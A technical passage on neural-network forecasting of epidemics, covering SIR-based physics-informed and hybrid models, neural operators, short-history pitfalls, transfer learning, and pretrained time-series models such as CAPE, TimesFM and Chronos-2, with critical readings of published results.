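The most common failure is a forecast that copies the last value one step late. Suppose a network predicts 462, 498 and 481 cases for a town's last three weeks, when the actual counts were 500, 480 and 430. The mean error is 36 cases, but the predictions differ by only one or two from the counts one week earlier, which were 460, 500 and 480. On a chart, the forecast looks like the true curve shifted to the right, and it misses the downturn. To check for this, one can move the forecasts back by one horizon and see whether the fit improves sharply.

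A network that only copies the latest case count can still have a high accuracy percentage. If cases grow by 3% a day, copying yesterday's count is 97% accurate. Lucas and colleagues noticed a milder form of this failure in their own one-week forecasts and in the hub's, which were too low while national cases rose and too high while they fell. Training on growth rates makes copying easy to spot, because the outputs of a network that copies stay near zero.

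A flat forecast can have two causes. If similar input windows led to a 40% rise in one wave and a 40% fall in another, training with squared error pushes the network towards predicting no change, the average of the two. That forecast is reasonable, but it needs a wide prediction interval. The other cause is saturation. Each entry of an LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1, so a network trained on small waves may already be producing the highest forecast it can. A forecaster can tell the two apart by raising the input counts and checking whether the forecast changes.

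Runaway growth is mainly a problem of recursive forecasts. At 5% growth a day, 1,000 daily cases become more than a million a day after 142 days, which is absurd for a city of one million people. Running the model for a year beyond its intended horizon quickly exposes the problem. Capping the forecast hides the problem without fixing its cause. If a network predicts growth from past counts alone, nothing makes its forecast slow down as people become immune, because the number still susceptible is not among its inputs.

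## Adding epidemic equations, and learning operators from data

Epidemic equations track how many people can still be infected, so they can predict a peak even if the training data contain none. But they include quantities that nobody observes directly, especially how fast the virus will spread in the coming weeks.

### The SIR equations

The SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

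$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I.$$

Here $I$ is the number of people infectious at one time, not the number of new infections. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of infectious people who recover each day, so the average infectious period is $1/\gamma$ days. The basic reproduction number $R_0=\beta/\gamma$ is the number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Once some people are immune, the effective reproduction number is $R_0S/N$, and the epidemic grows when this number is above 1.

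In a city of 1,000,000 with 900,000 susceptible and 10,000 infectious people, $\beta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.2$ give $0.4\times0.9\times10{,}000=3{,}600$ new infections and 2,000 recoveries in one day. The next day starts with 896,400 susceptible and 11,600 infectious people, a 16% increase in infectious people. Growth slows as $S$ falls, and the number of infectious people peaks when $S$ reaches 500,000.

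The equations calculate the number of infections, so forecasting case counts also requires the share of infections that tests detect and the reporting delay. Rojas-Campos, Stelz and Nieters (2023), in *Learning COVID-19 Regional Transmission Using Universal Differential Equations in a SIR model*, list further assumptions of the equations, including that the population mixes evenly and the contact rate is constant. Many COVID-19 models add a group of exposed people who are infected but not yet infectious (SEIR), and some add deaths.

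### Penalizing a network for breaking the equations

A physics-informed neural network takes time as its input and gives $S$, $I$ and $R$ as its outputs. Write $\mathbf{s}(t)$ for these outputs and $f$ for the right-hand side of the equations. Training minimizes

$$\text{squared error on the data}\;+\;\lambda\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big|\frac{d\mathbf{s}}{dt}(t_i)-f(\mathbf{s}(t_i))\Big|^2 .$$

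Software computes the slope of the network's curve exactly. Suppose the curve for the city shows infectious cases rising by 1,200 a day, but the equations require a rise of 1,600. The gap is 400, or 0.0004 of the population. The loss includes the square of this gap, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Training can adjust $\beta$ and $\gamma$ along with the network's weights.

The penalty applies only at the chosen times $t_i$. If these all lie in the past, the forecast need not satisfy the equations. If they include future dates, the network approximates what an ordinary numerical solver would produce from the same rates. The approximation may be poor, since such networks can diverge from traditional solvers when data are sparse, as Detorakis (2024) notes in *Practical Aspects on Solving Differential Equations Using Deep Learning*.

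*EINNs* (Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues, 2022) combines a physics-informed network with a recurrent one. The physics-informed network learns an SEIR model that includes deaths and has rates that can change from day to day. The recurrent network takes 13 signals as input, including mobility, symptom surveys and hospital admissions, and makes the forecasts. Training makes the two networks' internal representations more similar, so that the recurrent network can also be penalized for violating the equations.

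They forecast weekly deaths, not cases, for the United States and 47 states from September 2020 to March 2021. The table gives the root mean squared error divided by average weekly deaths.

| Model | 1–4 weeks ahead | 5–8 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Combined networks (EINNs) | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| US hub's baseline | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Physics-informed network alone | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network alone | 1.09 | 1.19 |
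| Equations alone | 2.35 | 7.14 |

The combination clearly beat its parts, none of which beat the baseline on its own. Its advantage over the baseline fell from about 33% in the first four weeks to 9% in the next four. Rodríguez and colleagues used fully revised data, so the errors would probably have been larger in real-time forecasting.

Models that use epidemic equations also need less data, provided the equations are right. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-informed network with a conventional random simulation, both using the same SEIR equations with deaths and 16 age groups. On two simulated waves, both had errors 72–91% below the last-value baseline, and forecasts made after only four weeks of data were already close. The simulation was more accurate than the network.

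They then forecast weekly deaths in London's first wave. Mean absolute error was 2.5 times the baseline's for the network and 3.6 times for the simulation. Both methods estimated a single reproduction number from the data so far and did not account for lockdowns or changes in behaviour. During the growth phase and around the peak, their forecasts three and four weeks ahead were about four to seven times too high. The abstract's claim that the network performs better on real data compares it with the simulation, not the baseline.

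### A network inside the equations

A universal differential equation keeps the known equations and replaces an unknown term with a neural network. For example, the constant $\beta$ can be replaced by a small network $\beta_\phi$ whose inputs are mobility and the current state of the epidemic. A solver runs the equations forward, the loss measures how far the solution is from the data, and gradient descent adjusts the weights $\phi$ by backpropagating through the solver's steps. The equations ensure that everyone who leaves $S$ enters $I$, whatever the network outputs, while a physics-informed network satisfies that rule only approximately.

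If the date is the network's only input, the future transmission rate is again an extrapolation. Kuwahara and Bauch (2023), in *Predicting COVID-19 pandemic waves with biologically and behaviorally informed universal differential equations*, instead modelled transmission and mobility together, and trained on the first wave to predict the second. They also built simple expectations into the training, such as that transmission should rise with mobility. The model then predicted a second wave larger than the first, whereas without these expectations it predicted a second wave only 25% of the time, and usually a smaller one. Such predictions, which they call qualitatively correct, are useful for planning but don't give next week's case count.

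Rojas-Campos and colleagues combined an SIR model with a neural network for infections arriving from neighbouring regions. They simulated ten regions for 500 days, trained on the first 250 and tested on the rest. The hybrid followed the outbreak more accurately than a single-region SIR model or a network alone, though its accuracy fell towards the end. They used the exact numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people from the simulation, which no health authority has. To forecast a real outbreak, they would also have to predict infections in the neighbouring regions, because the network needs those numbers for every future day.

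### Learned drift and noise

A stochastic differential equation adds random shocks. Applied to the logarithm of the transmission rate, $x=\ln\beta$, it reads

$$dx=f_\theta(x,t)\,dt+g_\phi(x,t)\,dW .$$

One network gives the drift $f_\theta$, which is the expected change per day, and another gives the noise level $g_\phi$. $W$ is Brownian motion. Over a short step $\Delta$, the change in $x$ is approximately normal with mean $f_\theta\Delta$ and variance $g_\phi^2\Delta$. Training makes the observed steps as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of

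$$\frac{(x_{t+\Delta}-x_t-f_\theta\Delta)^2}{2g_\phi^2\Delta}+\tfrac12\ln(g_\phi^2\Delta).$$

The first term is large when a step is far from the expected one, and the second keeps the noise level from growing without limit.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4 today, the drift is zero and the noise level is 0.05. After 28 days, $\beta$ lies between 0.24 and 0.67 with 95% probability. With $\gamma=0.2$, the basic reproduction number is then between 1.2 and 3.4.

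The drift is much harder to learn than the noise. If both are constant, the standard error of the estimated drift is the noise level divided by the square root of the observation time, no matter how often one measures. In this example, 100 days of data give a standard error of 0.005 a day, and an error of that size changes the predicted $\beta$ by 15% over four weeks. In practice $\beta$ also has to be inferred from the counts, and unless the model treats reporting errors separately, it will fit them as random changes in transmission.

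### Learning a map from one curve to another

A neural operator, unlike a neural network operator, learns from many pairs of curves, such as the level of restrictions over a year and the epidemic that followed. Once trained, it can estimate the epidemic for a new restriction curve almost instantly.

DeepONet, one of the best-known designs, uses two networks:

$$\hat I(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{q} b_k\big(u(t_1),\dots,u(t_m)\big)\,\tau_k(t).$$

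The branch network takes the values of the input curve $u$ at fixed times and outputs the numbers $b_k$. The trunk network takes the prediction time $t$ and outputs the numbers $\tau_k(t)$. If the branch outputs 2 and 0.5, and the trunk outputs 0.04 and −0.02 for day 30, the prediction is $2\times0.04-0.5\times0.02=0.07$, or 7% of the population infectious.

A Fourier neural operator passes the whole curve through several layers. Each layer splits the curve into waves of different frequencies, multiplies the low-frequency waves by learned numbers, drops the high-frequency ones and converts the result back into a curve. It then adds a weighted copy of the layer's input and applies an activation function. The Fourier step treats the curve as if its end joined its beginning, which suits a repeating season better than a single outbreak, so users often pad the curve at the ends.

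Ziarelli, Parolini and Verani (2024), in *Learning epidemic trajectories through Kernel Operator Learning*, use a formula instead of gradient descent. A kernel $K(u,u_j)$ measures how similar two restriction curves are, and the predicted epidemic is

$$\hat V(u)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}K(u,u_j)\,\boldsymbol\alpha_j ,$$

where $M$ is the number of training curves. Solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficient vectors $\boldsymbol\alpha_j$ that reproduce the training epidemics. One version predicts the numbers in each group directly, and another predicts their daily changes and adds them up.

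Ziarelli and colleagues used only simulated epidemics. The restriction curve $u(t)$ ranges from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (total lockdown) and reduces the transmission rate from $\beta$ to $\beta(1-u)$. To compare kernels, they trained on 500 curves of four shapes (a pulse, a single step, a double step and a seasonal wave) and tested on 100 new curves of the same shapes. These epidemics had $R_0=4$ and lasted 100 time units. In a model where people can be reinfected, the best kernel's errors were always below 2%.

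A second test, with $R_0=2$ and only 5 time units, compared the method with a neural network that learns the right-hand side of the equations. These are the SIR results, with relative errors summed over the three groups.

| Method | Training curves | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 | 0.88% | 893 s |
| Kernel, direct | 100 | 1.6% | 0.7 s |
| Kernel, direct | 500 | 0.56% | 7.6 s |
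| Kernel, daily changes | 100 | 0.25% | 0.7 s |
| Kernel, daily changes | 500 | 0.08% | 6.3 s |

The gain in speed is impressive, but the task was easy. The recovery rate was 0.05, so 5 time units are a quarter of the average infectious period. The share of infectious people started at 1% and could only range from about 0.8% to 1.3%, whatever the restrictions.

Every epidemic in a training set also had the same starting point and the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A forecaster who starts from a different number of infections or faces a new variant would need new simulations. Because the kernel compares entire curves, a restriction planned for day 90 can change the predicted infections on day 10. The basic forms of DeepONet and the Fourier operator also allow later inputs to change earlier predictions.

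### What case counts leave undetermined

The main argument for adding epidemic equations is that they rule out impossible forecasts, such as more infections than there are people. The main objection is that very different epidemics can produce the same case counts.

Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional Order or False Memory*, prove this for an SIR model with an added parameter for memory of the past. If the transmission rate may vary freely, every admissible recovery rate and starting number of infections reproduces the data exactly. The ordinary SIR model is a special case, and there the proof is a simple recipe. Choose $\gamma$ and the starting value of $I$, then set each day's transmission rate to

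$$\beta_t=\frac{N\times\text{new infections}_t}{S_t\,I_t}.$$

Suppose a city of a million people starts with 500 infectious people and has 100, 120 and 144 new infections on three successive days, all of them reported.

| Day | New infections | $\beta$ if $\gamma=0.1$ | Reproduction number | $\beta$ if $\gamma=0.4$ | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
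| 2 | 120 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 144 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

Both versions fit perfectly. If transmission then stays at its day 3 value, the first predicts about 830 new infections a day two weeks later and the second about 143. Both recovery rates are plausible, since Rama and colleagues fix $\gamma$ at 0.4 and the behavioural model discussed below uses 0.1 as its default.

Even if $\beta$ is constant over time, early case counts in an ordinary SIR epidemic determine the growth rate $\beta-\gamma$ but barely constrain $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately. A growth rate of 0.1 a day is consistent with $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, where 15% of the population is infectious at the peak, and also with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.4$, where only 2% is. In simulations by Hossain and Alam, fits that were indistinguishable on early data predicted peaks that differed by 75%. Studies of individual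 patients can narrow the range for $\gamma$, and a forecaster should use that range rather than let the network fit $\gamma$ without limits.

An unknown detection rate causes similar problems. Suppose a city of a million people has confirmed 100,000 cases, and infection gives lasting immunity. Then 800,000 people are still susceptible if tests detect half of all infections, but only 500,000 are if tests detect a fifth. With $R_0=2$, the effective reproduction number is 1.6 in the first case, so the wave is still growing, and 1.0 in the second, so it has peaked. Death counts are less affected by undetected infections, which is one reason to forecast deaths instead, but relating deaths to infections requires an assumed fatality rate.

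### When people respond to the epidemic

People often have less contact with others when cases rise and relax when cases fall, so the transmission rate depends partly on the course of the epidemic. Few of the models in CDC's forecast hub account for this behaviour, according to UConn Today's *Human Behavior is Key to Building a Better Long-term COVID Forecast*.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, built this feedback into an SEIR model. They write the transmission rate as a product,

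$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\beta_0\times m_{\text{policy}}\times m_{\text{media}}\times m_{\text{compliance}},$$

in which each multiplier is 1 minus a maximum effect times a signal between 0 and 1. With the default $\beta_0=0.3$, half-strict rules give a policy multiplier of 0.75, and half-maximal compliance gives 0.8. Without media effects, the transmission rate falls to 0.18.

A small network predicts compliance from the past week's cases and the strictness of the rules. Its weights can't be negative, so predicted compliance never falls when either input rises. Training also limits how fast the prediction can change. In one test, removing these constraints raised the error by 33%.

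The data sets are very small. The table lists root mean squared errors, measured in cases, for the model and two of its competitors, a temporal convolutional network and an SEIR model in which transmission drops once cases pass a threshold.

| Data | SL-BiLEM | Convolutional network | SEIR with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, 14 days | 34.2 | 38.3 | 45.1 |
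| Influenza in a British boarding school, 14 days | 3.7 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| COVID-19 in Illinois schools, 47 observations | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The lead is clear for the boarding school, but on the cruise ship it is smaller than the reported spread of about 5 cases for either method. In Illinois, the simple threshold rule did slightly better. The Illinois schools had 383 cases, an average of about 8 per observation, so an error of 7 is large. Wang and colleagues did not test the last-value baseline, which might have done as well there.

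They also tested a sudden change in rules by training the models on 20 days of mild measures and then having them forecast 15 days of strict lockdown. Compared with ordinary conditions, SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%, from 7.1 to 10.9, while the convolutional network's rose by 1,142%, from 7.3 to 90.9. However, SL-BiLEM received the strictness of the lockdown as an input, and the convolutional network did not. An SEIR model that also includes the policy change is a fairer comparison, and its error was 21.9, about twice SL-BiLEM's. The paper doesn't say where the lockdown data came from, and the ordinary errors are identical to those for Illinois, so the percentages may compare two different data sets.

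### Choosing the future transmission rate

To forecast, all of these methods need an assumption about transmission after the last observation. The usual choices are a constant or piecewise linear rate, according to *A hypothesis-free bridging of disease dynamics and non-pharmaceutical policies* (2021). That paper instead predicts the rate from policies announced in advance. This works only if governments keep to their plans and people respond to the rules as they did before.

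The table shows how much the choice matters for the first city, which has 3,600 new infections today. It gives the results of running the same SIR equations forward for two weeks under three assumptions.

| Transmission rate from tomorrow | New infections on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.4 | 19,700 |
| Falls to 0.2 because of a lockdown | 1,500 |
| Falls by 29% for every doubling of daily infections | 7,400 |

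A physics-informed network with constant rates makes the first assumption. SL-BiLEM combines the second and third, so it needs a schedule of future rules as well as a learned response to cases. A stochastic equation gives a distribution of paths instead of a single one, but assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones. A neural operator trained on restrictions needs the entire future restriction curve as input. A recurrent network such as the one in EINNs involves no explicit choice of assumption, but it still assumes that mobility and the other signals will be followed by the same changes as in the training data.

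Published tests sometimes avoid the problem by using data from after the forecast date. *From policy to prediction* (2022) gave its model the recorded policy and mobility data for the test period, then compared the resulting curve with confirmed cases.

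## Working with a short history

Forecasters who use epidemic equations need less data, but they still have to estimate the equations' rates from the case counts. A neural network without these equations has to learn everything from the counts, and a single case series contains much less information than its length suggests.

### Counting the examples

Suppose a region has 300 daily counts and a network uses 28 days to predict the next 14. The number of windows is

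$$300-28-14+1=259.$$

A 300-day series contains 259 windows of 42 days, but neighbouring windows share 41 days, and only seven windows fit into the series without overlapping. All 259 may come from one or two waves, so the training data can contain hundreds of examples of growth but only one peak. Setting aside the last 60 days for testing and the 60 before them for validation leaves 139 windows for training, or four without overlap.

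We can also estimate the number of independent observations from the correlation $\rho$ between one day's growth rate and the next. If this correlation decays geometrically as the days get further apart, $n$ days determine the average growth rate about as well as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent days would. With $\rho=0.9$, 300 days are equivalent to about 16 independent days.

A one-layer LSTM with $h$ units and $d$ inputs has three gates and a candidate memory. Each of these four parts has $h(h+d)$ weights and $h$ constants, so the total is

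$$4h(h+d+1).$$

An LSTM with 32 units and one input has $4\times32\times34=4{,}352$ adjustable numbers, and an output layer for 14 days adds 462. The LSTM alone has about 17 adjustable numbers per window and over 600 per non-overlapping window. Training can still work, because early stopping limits how closely the weights fit the noise. But many sets of weights fit the same wave equally well and then give different forecasts, and there is no way to tell from the data which set is right.

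### Old data from a different epidemic

Waiting for more data helps only if the older data still apply. A new variant changes the time between successive infections, and a change in testing changes the share of infections that are counted. Vaccination can change what a given growth rate means.

A network that learned from the first wave of an epidemic, using growth rates alone, can predict the peak of another wave far too early. In the SIR example, a city of a million people has a transmission rate of 0.4 and a recovery rate of 0.2. Growth in its first wave slows to 4% a day when 600,000 people are still susceptible. By then about 107,000 people are infectious, and the peak is four days away. If vaccination had left 600,000 people susceptible and only 1,000 were infectious, infections would also grow by 4% a day, but the peak would be about three months away.

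Influenza forecasters had a similar problem in early 2020, when COVID-19 distorted counts of flu-like illness. Models trained on earlier seasons failed, according to the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022). *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (2020) kept the old flu model and adapted it with COVID-19 signals that followed the new pattern more closely.

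Older data can still be useful, especially at longer horizons. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, trained a network that combines an LSTM with attention on either 3 or 20 years of US data on flu-like illness. Over a six-month test, the longer history cut the mean squared error of four-week-ahead forecasts from 1.036 to 0.746 (on standardized data). For one-week-ahead forecasts, the shorter history did better (0.077 against 0.099). Refitting another network every 10 weeks instead of every 200 also helped, but lowered its average error by only 4%.

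### A smaller network

The simplest remedy is to use fewer weights. An LSTM with four units has 96, and a linear model that uses the last 28 days has 29. Regularization instead restricts a larger network. Weight decay, for example, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so training makes a weight larger only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

Jafari and colleagues tried a "TinyLSTM" with only a few units on about three years of flu hospital admissions. Among models that used only these data, it had the lowest average error, 0.00262, compared with 0.00329 for an ordinary LSTM and 0.00345 and 0.00361 for two transformers. On the 20-year series of flu-like illness, one of these transformers did slightly better than the LSTM and the other slightly worse.

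Even a small network relies on the coming weeks resembling the region's own past. If the network is too small, its error is high even on the training data and its forecasts are too flat. If it is too large, its training error is far below its validation error, and its forecasts for next week vary with the random starting weights.

### Pooling regions

A pooled model has one set of weights for many regions but forecasts each region from its own recent counts. Fifty regions with 300 days each provide 12,950 windows. The gain is smaller than it looks, because a national wave reaches most regions at about the same time. If every pair of regions has a correlation of $r$, then $m$ regions are worth

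$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. Fifty regions are worth only 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8, and 3.2 if it is 0.3. Pooling regions from countries whose waves came at different times therefore adds more than pooling neighbouring counties.

The regions don't need similar case numbers, since scaling the counts or using growth rates adjusts for differences in size. But the same recent pattern should tend to lead to the same outcome in each region, and case definitions and reporting delays should be similar. When these conditions don't hold, forecasts for some regions are consistently too high or too low even though the average error looks acceptable, so errors should be checked separately for each region.

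Jafari and colleagues also tested networks on regions left out of training. One week ahead, the squared error of PatchTST, a transformer that works on short blocks of a series, rose from 0.127 for later weeks in its training regions to 0.166 in the left-out regions. The error of an LSTM rose from 0.122 to 0.197. The data covered only ten regions. Jafari and colleagues split them by region rather than by date, so the training data may have included the same winters from other regions, which would make the test easier than a real forecast for a new region.

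### Transfer from another wave or disease

Transfer learning starts with weights trained on other data, such as counts from an earlier wave, a country further into the outbreak or another disease. The forecaster can use those weights unchanged, retrain only the last layer on the new counts, or fine-tune all layers in very small steps. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* describes a COVID-19 model that used meta-learning to search for starting weights that adapt quickly to a country early in its outbreak.

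Roster, Connaughton and Rodrigues (2022) tested when transfer learning works in *Forecasting new diseases in low-data settings using transfer learning*. They simulated a source disease with a transmission rate of 0.191 and a recovery rate of 0.05 per time step, then nine target diseases with other rates. For a target with rates of 0.25 and 0.01, the transferred networks performed better than models trained on plenty of data from the target. For the target furthest from the source, with rates of 0.35 and 0.15, the models trained on target data performed better.

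Roster and colleagues conclude that the source disease must be chosen carefully, but their results show that this is hard. If the simulated death rate was the same for all the diseases, the source initially grew by about 0.11 per step, the target that benefited by 0.21 and the one that didn't by 0.17. A forecaster who matched diseases by early growth would have paired the source with the target that didn't benefit. How long people stay infectious and how quickly the susceptible population runs out also matter, and nobody knows either with much confidence early in an outbreak. Roster and colleagues count a new strain or a change in contacts as a "new disease", so an earlier COVID-19 wave can be a poor source too.

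Jafari and colleagues also found that a related disease was not always the best source of pretraining data. The table gives the average squared error of two transformers with different pretraining, for forecasts of flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead.

| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Flu hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4, about 100,000 series from many fields | 0.415 | 0.443 |
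| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic in California | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Pretraining on COVID-19 deaths made iTransformer worse, while pretraining on road traffic data helped both networks slightly. Hospital admissions data helped most, but it covered only about the last three seasons, so the pretraining may have included winters from the test period.

When transfer fails, the forecasts usually follow the pattern of the source disease. A model pretrained on influenza may predict a winter peak during a summer wave of COVID-19, or a decline after the number of weeks typical of influenza. The simplest check is to train the same network without the transferred weights and compare the two models' forecasts for recent weeks. If the transferred version is worse, more fine-tuning may not fix it.

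### Training on simulated epidemics

Simulation can generate as many epidemics as computing time allows, and it provides the numbers of susceptible and immune people, which real surveillance lacks. Mantis is a forecasting model trained entirely on simulated data. According to *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulations, public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis.

*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes another such model, CAPE. Its simulator has 12 possible compartments, including exposed, hospitalized, vaccinated and quarantined people. Each simulated disease has three to seven of them, always including susceptible and infectious. The simulator picks rules for moving between compartments from a list of 28, draws the rates at random and rejects impossible combinations, such as a disease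 with no route to infection. Half of the simulations include seasonal effects, and half divide the population into groups with different contact rates. The output is one to five years of weekly data with random noise.

CAPE smooths the infection curve and cuts it into blocks of four weeks. A transformer turns each block and those before it into a list of numbers, $\mathbf h_i$. The model also has a learned list $\mathbf z_c$ for each compartment $c$, called a prototype. It compares the prototype with the history and forms a weighted average:

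$$\mathbf h'_c=\sum_i a_{c,i}\,\mathbf h_i.$$

The weights $a_{c,i}$ come from the usual attention formula, with $\mathbf z_c\cdot\mathbf h_i/\sqrt D$ as the scores, where $D$ is the length of the lists. For example, the result for the vaccinated compartment summarizes the information in the infection curve about the number of vaccinated people.

A second attention step combines the compartments, each divided into six learned population groups. The model then predicts the next four weeks for every compartment. Since the simulator provides the true values, training can penalize errors in the hidden compartments as well as in infections. It also penalizes errors in an estimate of the effective reproduction number calculated from the attention weights.

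An optional second stage continues training on real case counts, using the first 20% of the series for eight diseases. To forecast, CAPE runs many times, each time leaving out about half of the optional compartments at random, and then combines the results. Each run represents a different guess about the structure of the disease.

Liu and colleagues tested CAPE on US records of 17 diseases from 1888 to 2017, including measles, polio and influenza but not COVID-19. In this zero-shot test, CAPE received 32 weeks of national counts and predicted the next four weeks without fine-tuning. The term "zero-shot" better fits the version trained only on simulations, because the other version had a second training stage that used eight of the 17 diseases. Even for the simulation-only version, Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose the amount of smoothing and the rule for combining runs.

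CAPE had a lower squared error than the best competitor for 11 of the 17 diseases. Its average error was about a third lower than that of ARIMA, the strongest competitor overall, but almost all of this difference came from one disease.

| Mean squared error, standardized | CAPE, simulations only | CAPE, both stages | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 diseases | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.235 |
| Influenza | 0.450 | 0.435 | 1.725 |
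| The other 16 diseases | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.142 |

Several other models did better than CAPE on influenza. On the remaining diseases, CAPE and ARIMA were about equal, which is a good result for CAPE because it had never been fitted to those series. The trained networks did much worse, with average errors of 0.46 for a GRU and 0.97 for PatchTST. The comparison did not include the last-value baseline.

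CAPE detected 87% of outbreaks, compared with 74% for Moirai, a general pretrained model. Some of this gain probably came from the rules for combining CAPE's runs. Liu and colleagues designed most of them to favour high predictions, because they consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates.

The hidden compartments seem to help. In a separate test on six diseases, pretraining on simulated infection curves alone gave an average error of 1.047, about the same as always predicting the series' mean. Adding the compartments reduced the error to 0.400, and adding the population groups reduced it to 0.371. Pretraining on a wider variety of diseases also helped. With the same number of real training examples, the error was 0.338 when pretraining used diseases with similar curves, 0.324 when it used dissimilar ones and 0.309 when it used all of them. This need not contradict Roster and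 colleagues, who transferred from a single disease, which has to be similar to the target. Using many different diseases can make up for not knowing which one is similar.

Simulations must cover the processes that produce the real counts, including how people report cases. CAPE's simulator adds random noise, which doesn't reproduce the effects of a laboratory backlog or the end of free testing. Its simulated diseases may also be weighted too heavily towards very contagious ones. Read literally, the published formula for the basic reproduction number gives a median of about 12, with almost a third of the simulated diseases at the upper limit of 18. These values are typical of measles. When simulations don't match the real data well, forecasts tend to follow smooth textbook waves and miss abrupt changes that the simulator can't produce.

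### Pretrained forecasting models

General pretrained models use the same idea with much broader data. Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, trained Google's first TimesFM on roughly 100 billion time points, mostly Wikipedia page views, plus search trends and artificial series. The model has 200 million weights, but a user with 60 daily counts can enter those counts as input without having to estimate any of the weights.

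TimesFM cuts the series into patches of 32 days. A 60-day history doesn't fill two patches, so the software adds four zeros and marks them as values to ignore. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, attention combines it with earlier patches, and the last patch's output gives the next 128 days. For a two-week forecast, the user keeps the first 14. This works for any length of history because a random number of values at the start of each series were hidden during training, so the network was trained on every length from 1 to 512.

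Das and colleagues scale the whole series by the mean and standard deviation of its first patch, which could cause problems in a new epidemic. If the first month averaged 5 cases a day with a standard deviation of 4, a later count of 2,000 would become about 499 in scaled units, which is probably far from most of the training data. Dropping the earliest weeks or taking logarithms should help.

Chronos-2, from Amazon, scales by the entire history. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, give the formula for a count $y$ as

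$$z=\sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the supplied counts. The inverse hyperbolic sine is nearly linear for small values and behaves like a logarithm for large ones. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200, a count of 900 becomes 1.44. An output of 1.8 converts back to 1,088 cases, so the forecast can exceed every count so far.

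The model then cuts the series into patches of 16 days and labels each value with its position in time and whether it was observed. A 60-day series needs four padding values to fill four patches. The network fills in empty patches for the future days all at once. For each future day it gives 21 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a similar design with patches of 32 values and nine quantiles. Earlier versions of TimesFM produced long forecasts block by block, so errors could accumulate.

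Both new models can also forecast several series together. Chronos-2 alternates between attention across time within each series and attention across all the series in a group at each time step. If cases in one country have risen two weeks before those in its neighbour, the model can use that pattern without changing its weights. It learned to do so from millions of artificial groups of series, some with built-in delays. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) explains a related method that teaches TimesFM to use example series supplied at forecast time.

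Joint prediction helps most when history is short. Ansari and colleagues report an especially large gain from it on 27 tasks whose series average fewer than 300 observations. They also forecast acute respiratory infection and flu-like illness in 31 European countries, over 67 test dates from October 2024 to January 2026. When Chronos-2 treated each country separately, it was about as good as RespiCast's combined forecast one week ahead and better at longer horizons. Predicting the countries jointly improved the longer-horizon forecasts further. As with COVID-LSTM, this comparison is too favourable to the model if its inputs included later revisions to the data. These seasonal illnesses also follow a more regular pattern than COVID-19 did in its first years.

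For COVID-19, Panja and colleagues found that the pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM usually had lower errors than networks trained on each data set. Such tests are fair only if pretraining did not include the test data. Training a network can still be worthwhile when the record is long. On 20 years of data on flu-like illness, a trained LSTM had an average error of 0.45, while older versions of Chronos had average errors of 0.68 or more.

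A pretrained model needs the new series to contain patterns like those in its training data, and joint prediction needs each series to help predict the others. If these conditions aren't met, the forecast may look like a plausible continuation of the last few weeks but not account for an announced lockdown. Adding a marker for restrictions helps only if the supplied history shows the effects of earlier restrictions. With joint prediction, a reporting backlog in one country can distort its neighbours' forecasts, so it is worth comparing forecasts made with and without it.

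### Choices for 60, 300 and 1,000 days

The following table is a judgment from this evidence, much of which concerns influenza and other diseases. It assumes 28-day inputs and 14-day forecasts.

| Daily counts | Windows (without overlap) | What to try first | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 (1) | The last-value baseline and a pretrained model, run jointly with countries further into the outbreak | Training a network on this series alone |
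| 300 | 259 (7) | A pretrained model, and a linear model or very small network pooled over regions | A 32-unit LSTM for one region |
| 1,000 | 959 (23) | A small pooled network, retrained every few weeks, alongside a pretrained model | Giving every past wave equal weight |

The form of CAPE that Liu and colleagues tested needs 32 weeks of counts, so it can't be used with a 60-day history. With 300 days, it is worth comparing with the general models. The last-value baseline belongs in the comparison whatever the length of the history.

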